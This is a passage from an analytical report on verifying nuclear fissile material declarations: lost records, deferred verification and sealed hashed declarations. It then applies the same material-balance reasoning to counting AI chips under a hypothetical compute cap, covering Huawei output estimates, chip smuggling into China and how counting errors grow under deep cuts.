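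Enforcement might make a larger margin acceptable. If other states could rebuild their weapons quickly, or had agreed in advance on a joint response, a state with 20 secret bombs might gain only a brief advantage. But the ability to rebuild quickly would worry other states, and governments might hesitate to confront a state that could use its bombs. Enforcement is therefore a more convincing remedy at a limit of 300 weapons, where the other parties would still be armed, than at zero.

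For the stages before zero, the tolerance could vary with the size of the stock. Podvig and colleagues mention that the Trilateral Initiative, a project of the United States, Russia and the IAEA, considered treating 1 per cent of an inventory as a significant quantity. For Russia's 88 tonnes of weapon plutonium that would be 880 kg, enough for 220 weapons. For Britain's 3.2 tonnes it would be 32 kg, enough for eight. A percentage suits large arsenals, but as stocks fell the permitted error would soon become too small for inspectors to measure. At 1 tonne of plutonium it would be only 10 kg, while the uncertainty from past production could still be hundreds of times that.

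Some governments cite these difficulties as a reason to leave existing stocks out of a fissile material treaty. Diakov accepts that verification can probably never remove the uncertainty, but he does not conclude that verification is pointless. He argues that how much confidence is enough is ultimately a political judgement, which depends on trust between the parties and what they expect to gain as well as on technical analysis. A government might reasonably accept the risk of 60 hidden weapons under a treaty that removed 3,000 declared ones, but it would be less likely to accept that risk under a treaty that removed the last 100.

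## When to declare: lost records, later corrections and deferred verification

No government is now negotiating cuts deep enough for a hidden stock to matter much, so baseline declarations might seem able to wait until one does. The case for acting earlier concerns the evidence that inspectors would need by then. It has four steps:

1. Inspectors can test a declaration for completeness only if they have historical evidence of production and removals.
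2. That evidence disappears over time.
3. A government cannot buy lost evidence back when it finally wants deep cuts.
4. States should therefore declare their stocks now, and preserve the evidence behind them.

In South Africa, old operating logs helped inspectors reduce a margin of hundreds of kilograms of HEU to under 25 kilograms. Alexander Glaser and Malte Göttsche, in the collection by Podvig and colleagues, warn that further delay means losing such information for good as owners dismantle plants, records vanish and former operators die. But how much is lost depends on the kind of evidence and how its owners treat it.

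### Evidence that disappears

The best-documented loss of paper records occurred in Britain. In 1998 the government's Strategic Defence Review called for a historical account of the country's military plutonium and HEU. The uranium part, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006), found that a considerable number of the early records no longer existed. Podvig and colleagues quote its explanation that the law required companies to keep such records for only 30 years, and that in some cases companies had destroyed them at that age. A company could therefore have lawfully thrown out a 1955 delivery note in 1985, thirteen years before the government asked for a history. The practice has since stopped, but "too late for the purposes of this review".

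The earlier plutonium account shows how much can be established from incomplete records. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, staff relied mainly on annual accounts and delivery records from Sellafield, which they compared with any surviving receipts at Aldermaston, the weapons laboratory. They had very high confidence in the records from the 1980s and 1990s but less in those from before the mid-1960s. According to the full report, *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, the 0.29-tonne surplus in the British plutonium account is only 1.7 per cent of the 16.83 tonnes Aldermaston had acquired. But it is enough for about 70 weapons, and the ministry could only suggest poor early records as the likely cause.

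The same review could not establish whether any British civil plutonium went into American weapons before 1964. Britain sent the United States plutonium from both its civil and its military programmes. The ministry thinks it very unlikely that any of the civil plutonium was used in weapons, but the records that could settle the question do not exist.

Losses on this scale are not universal. *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) notes that the operating records of many, perhaps all, American plutonium production reactors have reportedly survived. Paper records can last for decades in a good archive, but owners often discard them to save space. A rule against discarding them would prevent most of that loss.

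Inspectors also need people who can interpret the records. When Reistad and colleagues examined the logs of a Norwegian reactor, one of its long-time operators had to explain some of the entries. Former employees gave inspectors in South Africa similar help. An operator who was 30 when American plutonium production peaked in 1964 would be 92 in 2026. Most other large military programmes stopped production by the early 1990s, and someone who was 30 then would now be in their sixties. Inspectors could still interview many of that generation, but not for much longer.

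Old plants are radioactive and expensive to maintain, so their owners have good reasons to demolish them. If they do so without first sampling known positions in the core, they destroy the best physical check on the logbooks. Some owners fill a reactor with concrete instead, which keeps the core in place but makes it much harder to sample.

When material is removed from a stockpile, there may be only one chance to measure it. The United States buries plutonium waste at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico and records the amount to the nearest gram. But *Deferred Verification* (2017), a proposal from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, points out that nobody can check the figure once the containers are underground. The chance may already have passed at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where Soviet underground tests left plutonium in the ground. The United States, Russia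 and Kazakhstan finished securing it in 2012. According to Podvig and colleagues, no government has declared this material to the IAEA, and it apparently does not appear in any national inventory.

Digital files are easier to store than paper, but someone has to keep copying them to new equipment and checking them for damage. It is also hard to show that a file is original, because an altered copy can look the same as a genuine one. The owner can limit this problem by publishing a hash, a short string of characters that a standard procedure calculates from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different string. Reistad and colleagues published a hash for a week of reactor data from 2010, but only after opening the file in 2021, so it cannot reveal any changes made in the eleven years before.

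### Three attempts to work from documents

The Norwegian reactor, JEEP II, ran at Kjeller from 1966 to 2018 with a power of 2 megawatts. Reistad and colleagues believe their study was the first to try to recover a reactor's history from its operating records. In July 2021 they went through the archive and found that all the handwritten logbooks had survived, although no regulation required the owners to keep them.

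The reactor's automatic recorders had also drawn sensor readings on rolls of paper, using about 700 metres of paper in a typical year. Only about 75 rolls remained, covering 2008 to 2013, and the ink on some had faded. A label on their shelves had instructions for staff to discard them after five years.

The researchers used those rolls to compare two measurements of the reactor's power during a week in early 2010. One was the difference in temperature between the water entering and leaving the core, which a recorder had drawn on paper. The other was the current in radiation detectors around the reactor, which rises and falls with the rate of fission and which another recorder had stored digitally. The reactor shut down six times on 6 February, and the two records matched. An operator had also written down the main readings by hand at least once an hour, so a forger would have had to alter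 all three sources consistently.

The researchers calculated from these records that the reactor had run at 66.9 per cent of its capacity that week and produced 9.36 megawatt-days of heat. At the ratio von Hippel found for Hanford, this heat would correspond to about 8 grams of plutonium. But this was one week out of some 2,700, and the researchers did not trace how fuel moved into and out of the core. Inspectors would also need that information, because a reactor's heat output does not show whether someone removed fuel early to extract plutonium.

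The study also reviews ways to detect forgery. Chemists can test whether an ink was sold at the date on the page, and special equipment can reveal the impressions that writing left on sheets underneath. Dating the paper is harder, and a forger could use old blank stock. If serious doubts remained, Reistad and colleagues expect inspectors to return to physical samples. They also wonder why a state would forge its logs when it could claim to have lost them. After the British experience, such a claim would be hard to dismiss. Glaser and Göttsche suggest that states should describe their rules for keeping and destroying documents, which would at least let inspectors judge whether a loss was plausible.

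Kretzschmar and Göttsche (2023), in *Reconstructing nuclear histories*, describe a German project that has gained access to a larger and more relevant archive, the records of the former nuclear research programme at Karlsruhe. The programme included a pilot reprocessing plant and two heavy-water reactors, FR-II and MZFR, which operated between 1961 and 1984. It was civilian, but its records let researchers practise reconstructing the history of heavy-water reactors, which have no graphite to sample. The researchers are studying how to handle a very large archive, deal with gaps in it, and combine documents with measurements.

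Göttsche (2024), in *Reconstructing nuclear histories with archives*, compares the reactors' operating histories with measurements staff took during decommissioning. The two should agree because the radioactivity of the parts depends on how intensively the reactor ran. Demolition can therefore produce evidence as well as destroy it, if someone takes the measurements and keeps them. The comparison only tests whether existing documents agree with one another, so inspectors of a weapons programme would also want to take their own fresh samples.

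In 2008, during negotiations with five other countries, North Korea handed over 18,000 pages of such records to support the figure it had declared for its military plutonium. No other state has done this in recent times. The American government proposed a verification plan that would have given experts full access to the records, including the originals. Reistad and colleagues say that little is publicly known about the outcome. The documents may have helped American analysts, but outsiders cannot tell whether they supported the declaration.

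### What improves with waiting

Time has also helped inspectors. American officials corrected their estimates of plutonium waste decades after the event, and later samples of South Africa's neglected tails supported its operating records. Modern accounting gave the British government an accurate figure for its plutonium stock, which revealed that the old records were wrong. Computer models of reactors have also improved, and some of the best are now free.

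In each of these cases, something had survived that the better method could be used on. Diakov wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet validated a way of measuring past plutonium production in heavy-water reactors. A method developed in 2040 would be no use at a site where the owners had scrapped the reactor in 2035 and kept no samples.

| Evidence | What happens if governments wait | What would keep it usable |
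|---|---|---|
| Paper logs | Owners discard them and some inks fade | A ban on destruction, good storage and scanned copies |
| Operators' knowledge | People retire, forget and die | Recorded interviews, with the logs at hand |
| Reactor cores and enrichment equipment | Owners dismantle or seal them | Samples from documented positions |
| Digital files | Formats become obsolete and doubts about tampering grow | Regular copying and early publication of hashes |
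| Waste and tails in accessible stores | The material remains and instruments improve | Sampling before burial or reuse |
| Plutonium and HEU in weapons | Nearly all of it remains, and inspectors can weigh it once it is no longer secret | An exact record of the amount |

This is a stronger argument for preserving evidence than for declaring stocks, because inspectors in 2050 could apply new methods to good samples and complete logs even if the state had declared nothing in 2026.

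A government that declares in 2026 has to commit to a figure without knowing what evidence inspectors will eventually see or how well they will be able to measure it. If it waits until 2050, it can first find out which logs and reactor cores have survived, and then choose a figure that fits them. Declaring early therefore makes it riskier to lie, with little disadvantage to an honest government.

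### How deferred verification works

A state can make this commitment without letting anyone measure its warheads. Under the arrangement that UNIDIR proposes, it would declare its military stock at once, but inspectors would check the figure only as material left that stock. The arrangement has five steps:

1. The state divides its nuclear complex into two segments. The closed segment contains warheads, weapon components and other material in secret forms. The open segment contains everything else, including civil material, waste and every production plant, whether working or shut down.
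2. The state declares the exact amount in the closed segment. It should know how much plutonium and HEU is in each weapon, probably to the gram. For the open segment it gives its best estimate, which it may correct later.
3. Inspectors measure the material in the open segment and reconstruct the history of production and removals.
4. The state may take material out of the closed segment but may not add any. Before material leaves for disposal, the state converts it to a form that reveals no design secrets, and inspectors then weigh it.
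5. When the state has emptied the closed segment, inspectors enter and confirm that nothing remains.

The American plutonium account can illustrate such a scheme, although the United States has not agreed to one. Of the 95.4 tonnes in its measured stock, 67.7 were in weapons held by the Department of Defense or in weapons and components at Pantex, the plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. Suppose a state with the same figures places those 67.7 tonnes in the closed segment and the other 27.7 in the open one.

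| Tonnes of plutonium | At the declaration | After 30 tonnes have left | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in the closed segment, by subtraction | 67.7 | 37.7 | 0 |
| Weighed on leaving the closed segment | 0 | 30.0 | 67.7 |
| Already in the open segment | 27.7 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Total | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 |

Inspectors can track the contents of the closed segment by subtraction, without seeing a weapon, as long as they allow for radioactive decay, which is small and predictable. But the 2.4-tonne inventory difference in the American account would remain. Weighing the plutonium from the warheads would not explain it, so inspectors would have to look in the open segment.

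Suppose the state is dishonest and has 69.7 tonnes in weapons, not 67.7. The extra 2 tonnes would be part of the 2.4-tonne difference, which inspectors might put down to poor records. UNIDIR argues that the state would gain little, since inspectors would inevitably discover the extra plutonium when the state opened the closed segment. This is too optimistic, because the state could secretly move the 2 tonnes elsewhere before then. The proposal does not require it to list its closed sites at the outset, so inspectors could not watch every exit.

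A state could also cheat by overstating its closed stock. It could keep 2 tonnes of plutonium in a secret store, put only 65.7 tonnes in the closed segment, and still declare 67.7. Its accounts would look no worse than an honest state's, so this could conceal the secret stock for decades, although UNIDIR sees no benefit in overstatement. The fraud would fail at the end, when only 65.7 tonnes came out, unless the state brought the missing plutonium back. The state could not blame poor measurement, because it had claimed to know the amount almost exactly.

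Deferred verification can therefore show whether a state has handed over everything it declared, but inspectors still need the production history to learn whether the declaration was complete. They begin examining old reactors and logbooks at once, because that evidence deteriorates sooner. Weighing the plutonium in warheads can wait, since it loses less than 1 per cent of its mass in fifty years.

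The declared figure for the closed segment need not reveal the average amount of fissile material in a weapon, because the state can include other material to disguise it. This option also gives the state a reason to put as much material as possible into the closed segment before declaring it. UNIDIR accepts that drawback on the grounds that outsiders already cannot monitor most of this material.

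### Confidence gained over decades

UNIDIR expects that examining the open segment of a large programme will take decades and may never be complete. This slow process has precedents in Canada, West Germany and Japan, where the IAEA only gradually came to trust the initial reports.

Canada's past nuclear work, which was not purely civil, included separating about 17 kg of plutonium between 1949 and 1954 and later producing about 250 kg of weapon-grade plutonium in spent fuel for the United States. After its Additional Protocol took effect in 2000, Canada gave the IAEA more than 300,000 pages of documents about these activities. The Agency drew its broader conclusion for Canada in 2005. Some of the events were more than fifty years old by then, so evidence of that age can still be good enough if a government has kept it and helps inspectors use it.

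Canada, Germany and Japan are a limited guide to nuclear-armed states, because they had no closed segment and inspectors could follow all their nuclear material. Uneventful inspections are also better evidence against continuing secret production than against an old hidden stock, which gives inspectors little to notice. Thirty years of uneventful inspections would therefore do less to settle doubts about Russia or the United States than they did about Canada.

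### Eliminating material without a baseline

Podvig doubts that a scheme for eliminating fissile material would succeed without initial declarations, but he accepts that it could in principle. If a treaty obliges a state to give up all its material, inspectors need to know only that none is left at the end, not how much the state had at the start.

In *Watch them go*, Podvig and Snyder (2019) describe a method they call "contain and dispose". A state puts surplus material, or whole weapons, into a closed facility without letting anyone measure them, and declares the total amount inside. Inspectors monitor the perimeter so that no fissile material can enter or leave unnoticed. Inside, the state dismantles any weapons and converts the material, and inspectors weigh what comes out for disposal. When the declared amount has left, they check that the facility is empty.

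This works like deferred verification for a single site, except that the site has a known boundary from the beginning. The state does not have to declare what it holds anywhere else, and it could start with a small quantity. Inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons could take part because they would never see anything secret.

The method also avoids a problem with measuring secret objects. In one earlier system, a device would have shown inspectors only whether a container held more than 2 kg of plutonium. But a container at the Russian store at Mayak can hold two spheres of 2 kg each. A thousand full containers would hold 4 tonnes, and the device could have confirmed only 2 tonnes.

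"Contain and dispose" could do a great deal of good without a baseline, because nobody can put the material sent for disposal into a weapon. But measuring how much a state has given up doesn't establish how much it has kept.

A treaty that requires complete elimination also needs a production history. The state in the earlier example should have 70 tonnes left after its tests, waste and submarine fuel. If it hands over all 70 for disposal, the balance comes to zero, but if it hands over 65 and says that is all, inspectors have to decide whether 5 tonnes are missing or never existed. An opening declaration would have raised the same question earlier, when there was probably more evidence to answer it.

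South Africa dismantled its weapons before it declared its HEU, which shows that this order can work. But its programme was small and recent, and many of the logs had survived. Disposal in a larger programme could take much longer. In 2014 American officials expected to finish disposing of 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium some time between 2046 and 2060, and the government has since ended that programme. Governments that begin disposal without declarations have even more reason to preserve the evidence, because inspectors will need it decades later.

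### Objections to declaring early

Governments are most likely to object that a declaration would reveal secrets. The UK Ministry of Defence argues that technical information from the early years of a weapons programme is especially useful to a country trying to build a simple bomb, and the NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire one. These are good reasons not to publish old design and processing documents, but weaker reasons to withhold totals. The American figure of 67.7 tonnes, for example, also covers retired weapons and spare components, so it does not reveal the average content of an active warhead. States with small arsenals risk more by declaring, and may also worry that detailed site lists would help an enemy choose targets.

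A sealed declaration addresses part of that worry. Sébastien Philippe explains the method in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, a collection edited by Göttsche and Glaser. The state writes its full declaration but publishes only a hash of each entry, normally after adding a long random number to the entry so that nobody can find the contents by guessing. When the state later reveals an entry, inspectors recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. The state cannot feasibly substitute a different text. If another government suspects a particular site, the state can reveal only that site's entry and show that it had listed the site from the start.

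The seal shows when a state committed itself to a figure, but not whether the figure was true. Other governments would also have to register one set of hashes as the official declaration. Otherwise a state could prepare several versions and later open the most convenient one.

Honest governments also have reason to fear that others will treat their mistakes as fraud. The United States first announced that it had produced 994 tonnes of HEU, based on management reports, and later corrected this to 1,045 tonnes after a proper analysis of the accounts. (Both figures are on a different basis from von Hippel's 850 tonnes.) The 51-tonne difference is enough for about 3,400 weapons, so a suspicious rival might well have concluded that the first figure was a lie.

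UNIDIR proposes that states should face no penalty for correcting the figures for their open segments. It also suggests an amnesty for deliberate falsehoods, perhaps told by an earlier government, in return for a full explanation. Both ideas would make honesty easier, but unlimited corrections without penalty would also let a dishonest state declare too little and revise the figure only when inspectors were about to catch it. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring evidence for every correction and treating errors that a state reported itself more leniently than errors that inspectors found. Declaring early also helps, because a government that finds a mistake while the original staff are alive and the logs exist has a better chance of proving that the mistake was innocent.

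A wrong figure may also become hard to change, because diplomats may build a treaty around it and officials may be reluctant to admit the error. Publishing the margin of error and the method with every figure would make honest revision easier. A deliberately false figure is a harder problem, because the state could destroy the evidence against it during the decades inspectors would have to find it. An early declaration could therefore leave other governments worse informed than they expected unless the state also had a duty to preserve its records and plants.

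### Four things a state could do now

Governments have at least four options between silence and full disclosure, and could adopt them separately or one after another.

| Option | What others learn now | What inspectors gain later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence only | Nothing, or a list of what exists | Original logs, samples and interviews | The state can still fit its declaration to the evidence |
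| Commit to a sealed record | That a record exists | Proof of what the state had written by that date | Nobody can check the contents until the state opens them |
| Declare totals | How much the state says it has | A fixed figure to test | Too little detail to check removals |
| Declare full histories | Production and removals by site and year | Many figures to compare with physical evidence | The most work and the greatest risk to secrets |

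Preserving records and other evidence requires no treaty and reveals no secrets. A government could forbid its agencies and contractors to destroy operating records, interview retired staff, and take samples before demolishing a plant. A public index of the surviving records would also make it harder to claim later that they had never existed. Wood, Reid and colleagues argue in *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (2014) that this work is worth doing even if no disarmament treaty follows, because nobody can be sure that all fissile material is secure without knowing how much exists. States that still produce fissile material could start by preserving their current logs. According to Podvig and Snyder, these states were India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan in 2019.

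A sealed record suits a government that is willing to commit itself but not yet to disclose anything. The government still has to do most of the work of a full declaration, since it cannot change the entries later without revealing the change. That early work may be worthwhile in itself, because officials would have to search the archives while knowledgeable people could still help them.

Totals are quicker to publish. Mona Dreicer, in Göttsche and Glaser's collection, suggests that states could begin by declaring how many warheads they have and how much HEU and separated plutonium. Inspectors could not verify these totals directly, but outsiders could compare them with other information. In 1981, for example, a French trade union published the annual fuel throughput and burn-up of two military plutonium reactors, from which analysts can estimate how much plutonium the reactors made. Reprocessing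 plants also release krypton-85, a radioactive gas, and governments tracked its concentration in the air during the Cold War. Such checks are too rough to detect enough hidden material for a few weapons, but they could expose a grossly false total.

A full history gives inspectors the most to test, but a state can publish it in stages. Glaser and Göttsche describe several, from national production in each year to the yearly output of every plant. A government nervous about revealing its total stock could start with the history of a single closed reactor and let inspectors compare it with samples from the core before the owners dismantled the reactor.

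## How errors in counting AI chips affect a compute cap

Advanced AI systems run on specialised processors called AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the AI computing power a party may hold or use. No governments have agreed to one, but a cap on holdings would need a baseline, just as a limit on plutonium does. If a treaty required a country to give up 90 per cent of its chips, other governments would need to know how many it had at the start.

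### The chip balance

A declaration of chips is correct if the declared chips are in the declared data centres, and complete if the country has no others. Checking correctness mostly requires access to those data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. They think governments could begin such inspections immediately. But even a perfect count of the declared chips would not reveal an undeclared data centre.

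Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* for rules about how countries use their chips. Inspectors would have to check that declared uses follow the rules, and also rule out undeclared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, they would have to account for all the computing in known data centres and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Looking for hidden chips is a test of completeness. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that need thousands of chips for several months, so their approach could tolerate a few hundred missing chips.

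One way to look for hidden chips is to search for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect that to be unreliable, partly because developers are learning to spread the training of one AI model across many sites. Several small data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could then do the work of one large one. They would rather follow the chips from the factory, since only a few companies make them. That leads to a material balance for chips:

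Chip stock = chips made + imports − exports − failures and retirements

Suppose a country has made 400,000 chips, imported 1 million, exported 50,000 and lost 150,000 to failure and retirement. It should have 1.2 million. If its companies also smuggled in 300,000 chips that appear in no import record, it has 1.5 million, but its records still add up to 1.2 million. A dishonest state could also report working chips as scrapped, much as a nuclear-armed state could overstate how much fissile material it lost as waste.

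Most countries make no AI chips of their own, so inspectors could check a country's chip declaration against the sellers' records. They have no such check on most of the nuclear powers' fissile material, which those countries produced themselves.

### What outsiders know in late 2026

The most detailed public estimates come from *AI Chip Sales*, a database by the research group Epoch AI. It covers the five largest AI chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It expresses computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A chip's value in H100e is the number of 8-bit calculations it can perform each second, divided by the number an H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e.

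Epoch AI works mainly from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. For Nvidia, it starts with revenue from computing products ($102.3 billion in the financial year to January 2025), divides that among chip models and uses their prices to work out how many Nvidia sold. If the assumed price of a model is 10 per cent too low, the count of that model is about 11 per cent too high, however many quarters of accounts Epoch AI adds up. The quarters share this error, as weighings on a faulty scale do in a reprocessing plant.

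Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction from the central estimate, which is considerably wider than the 18 per cent margin on IPFM's estimate of Russian HEU. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed shipments of its recent chips, and least confident about Amazon.

Bookkeeping can also go wrong when nobody is trying to hide anything. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that its ownership estimates had in effect counted some of the cloud company Oracle's chips twice, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 per cent.

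Dividing the total between countries introduces further errors. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, customs records and production data suggest that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. These shares count chips by location, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns each chip to the company that controls it, regardless of where the data centre is or who rents it. A treaty would need one rule for all parties. If one party counted by location and another by ownership, an American company's data centre in Malaysia could appear in two declarations or in none.

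Among the large cases, China's AI chips are the hardest to count. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese AI computing as a lower bound because so little information is available. Most of the difficulty comes from two entries in China's balance, the chips it makes and the chips it imports illegally.

### How many chips Huawei made

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. Estimates of its 2025 output differ greatly. In June 2025, a US official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model, the 910C, in 2026. That was about twice the output for 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production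 Next Year*. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, projected 805,000 Ascends for 2025. Epoch AI estimates 800,000, which The Wire China places at the high end of the range.

| Origin of the estimate | Chips in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US government | At most 200,000 | Huawei's capacity to produce Ascends |
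| Bloomberg | About 300,000 | The 910C only |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | All Ascends |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | All Ascends |

By one comparison, SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's total output differ by about 50 per cent. The figures in the table differ by more because they do not all measure the same thing.

Much of the confusion is about dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations. Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes this "die bank" as the reason Huawei could make so many chips in 2024 and 2025. An official who counted only what Chinese factories could produce would have missed these dies. According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Bloomberg's projections include dies in Huawei's inventory and rely on Huawei's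 own estimates of how many would fail during production.

A stock of dies is a little like plutonium that a state has not yet put into warheads. Each 910C contains two dies, so 2.9 million dies could have supplied up to 1.45 million chips, and a count of finished chips would have missed those dies. But Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce in China. A complete declaration would therefore have to list unfinished chips and memory as well as working chips.

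The shortage of memory also gives analysts a second way to estimate output. Epoch AI adds up the memory available to Huawei in 2026 and concludes that it could support 1.5 million chips, which matches the number Huawei reportedly expects to ship. The total consists of 750,000 chips with a slower type of memory, 430,000 with stockpiled memory and some smuggled in 2025, 240,000 with new Chinese memory, and 80,000 with other smuggled memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) extends this approach to other leading designers by tracking the silicon, memory and packaging they use. A manufacturer that wanted to hide chips would then also have to hide its purchases of several components.

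The disagreement about China's domestic chip production in 2025 matters more for China's balance than for the world's. If all the chips were 910Cs, the gap between 200,000 and 800,000 is worth about 450,000 H100e, which is about 2 per cent of the world total but roughly a quarter of China's stock. China's domestic production is small compared with America's on any of these estimates. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts it at 1 to 4 per cent of American production in 2025.

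### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first adds up cases in which prosecutors or journalists have alleged that chips went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, which total almost 300,000 H100e. Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but an unknown number of other cases have probably gone undetected. Assuming the known cases are all genuine, smugglers moved about 375,000 H100e if 80 per cent of the smuggled chips were detected, and 3 million if 10 per cent were. Epoch AI considers any detection rate in that range plausible. After discounting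 for doubtful allegations, its central estimate is 530,000 H100e.

The second method starts with sellers inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and allows for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives 700,000 H100e. The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that the agreement is partly luck.

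Earlier studies were no more precise. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. It inferred from the sellers' claims about their stock that they had about 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. It estimated that 140,000 chips in total were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

One alleged case closely resembles an inventory difference in nuclear accounting. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, and that Nvidia had identified only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 chips amounted to about 111,000 H100e. The gap does not show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows that none may have reached China.

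Inspectors can also compare one country's accounts with another's, as they did with the two organisations that handled South Africa's HEU. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference, though trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit. The paperwork may also be false. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) describes 72 servers with advanced AI chips that had passed through Kuala Lumpur airport labelled as ordinary computer parts.

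Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e of legally imported and domestic chips at the end of 2025, and about 1.9 million including smuggled chips. If smuggling were the only uncertainty, the total could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates the stock from how much computing power Chinese AI services and training need. It gives a minimum of 558,000 H100e, rising to 2.8 million if Chinese companies use only 20 per cent of their total capacity on average. This range is consistent with Epoch AI's but too wide to narrow that estimate.

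The smuggled chips amount to about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which was roughly 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. A gap of that size could easily go unnoticed in a global count because of rounding and late deliveries, but the same chips make up about a third of China's stock.

### What a 90 per cent cut would leave

The simplest cap to verify would require each country to destroy part of its stock of AI chips, because inspectors can watch a chip being crushed much more easily than they can establish what a working chip is calculating. But unlike a surplus warhead, which has no civilian use apart from the HEU in it, even an old chip can do useful work, so a government would lose something of economic value with every chip it destroyed.

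Suppose a country has 1 million chips and a treaty is meant to leave it with 10 per cent, or 100,000. If inspectors miss 5 per cent of the original stock, or 50,000 chips, the country could keep those as well as the 100,000 it is allowed. It would then have 150,000 chips, 50 per cent more than the treaty intended.

The result is slightly different if the treaty demands 90 per cent of the counted chips. The inspectors have counted 950,000, so the country destroys 855,000 and keeps 95,000. With the uncounted 50,000, it has 145,000, or 14.5 per cent of the original stock. In general, if the treaty lets a country keep a share k of its counted chips, and inspectors miss a share u of the whole stock:

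share left = k(1 − u) + u

The next table applies this formula to cuts of different depths.

| Share the treaty lets a country keep | Left if inspectors miss 5% | Excess over the intended amount | Left if inspectors miss 20% | Excess over the intended amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% | 0.6% | 92% | 2% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 45% | 28% | 180% |
| 1% | 5.95% | 495% | 20.8% | 1,980% |

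As with warheads, hidden chips make up a larger share of what remains after a deeper cut, because their number stays the same. A fairly poor count would be enough for a 50 per cent cut, but a 99 per cent cut would require an extremely good one.

The smuggling estimates show that a real cut could remove much less compute than intended. If inspectors counted only China's 1.2 million H100e of legal and domestic chips, and China destroyed 90 per cent of them, it would keep 120,000 H100e from the counted stock and all 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips. The total of 780,000 H100e would be about 42 per cent of its original stock. At the low end of the smuggling estimate it would keep about 28 per cent, and at the high end about 61 per cent.

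This is close to a worst case, because China could declare the smuggled chips. It has no law against selling them, and its government might want to know where they are. But the companies that own them might fear American penalties and hide them from the Chinese government too, so even an honest national declaration could omit many of them. Negotiators could reduce that risk by promising not to punish owners who come forward, as UNIDIR suggests for past nuclear accounts.

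A treaty that accepted the same percentage error on both sides would look much riskier to China than to the United States, because the American stock is much larger. If 72 per cent of the world's computing power was in the United States at the end of 2025, the American stock was about 16 million H100e. A 5 per cent error in that figure would be 800,000 H100e, more than 40 per cent of China's entire stock. A 5 per cent error in China's stock would be about 95,000 H100e, or 0.6 per cent of the American stock.

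### Could governments count to within 5 per cent?

An optimist might expect intelligence agencies to estimate a rival's stock of AI chips to within 5 per cent without much difficulty. With no treaty limiting chips, companies have had little reason to hide them, so ordinary sales records, delivery notes and accounts should exist. Governments that wanted an agreement could also share their records during the negotiations. A margin of 5 per cent would be good enough for a modest first deal, such as one in which each side destroyed half its chips.

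With a margin of 5 per cent, a state could be confident of hiding only about 1 per cent of its stock, by the National Research Council's one-fifth rule. If it did, a 90 per cent cut would leave it with 10.9 per cent of its original stock, or 9 per cent more than intended.

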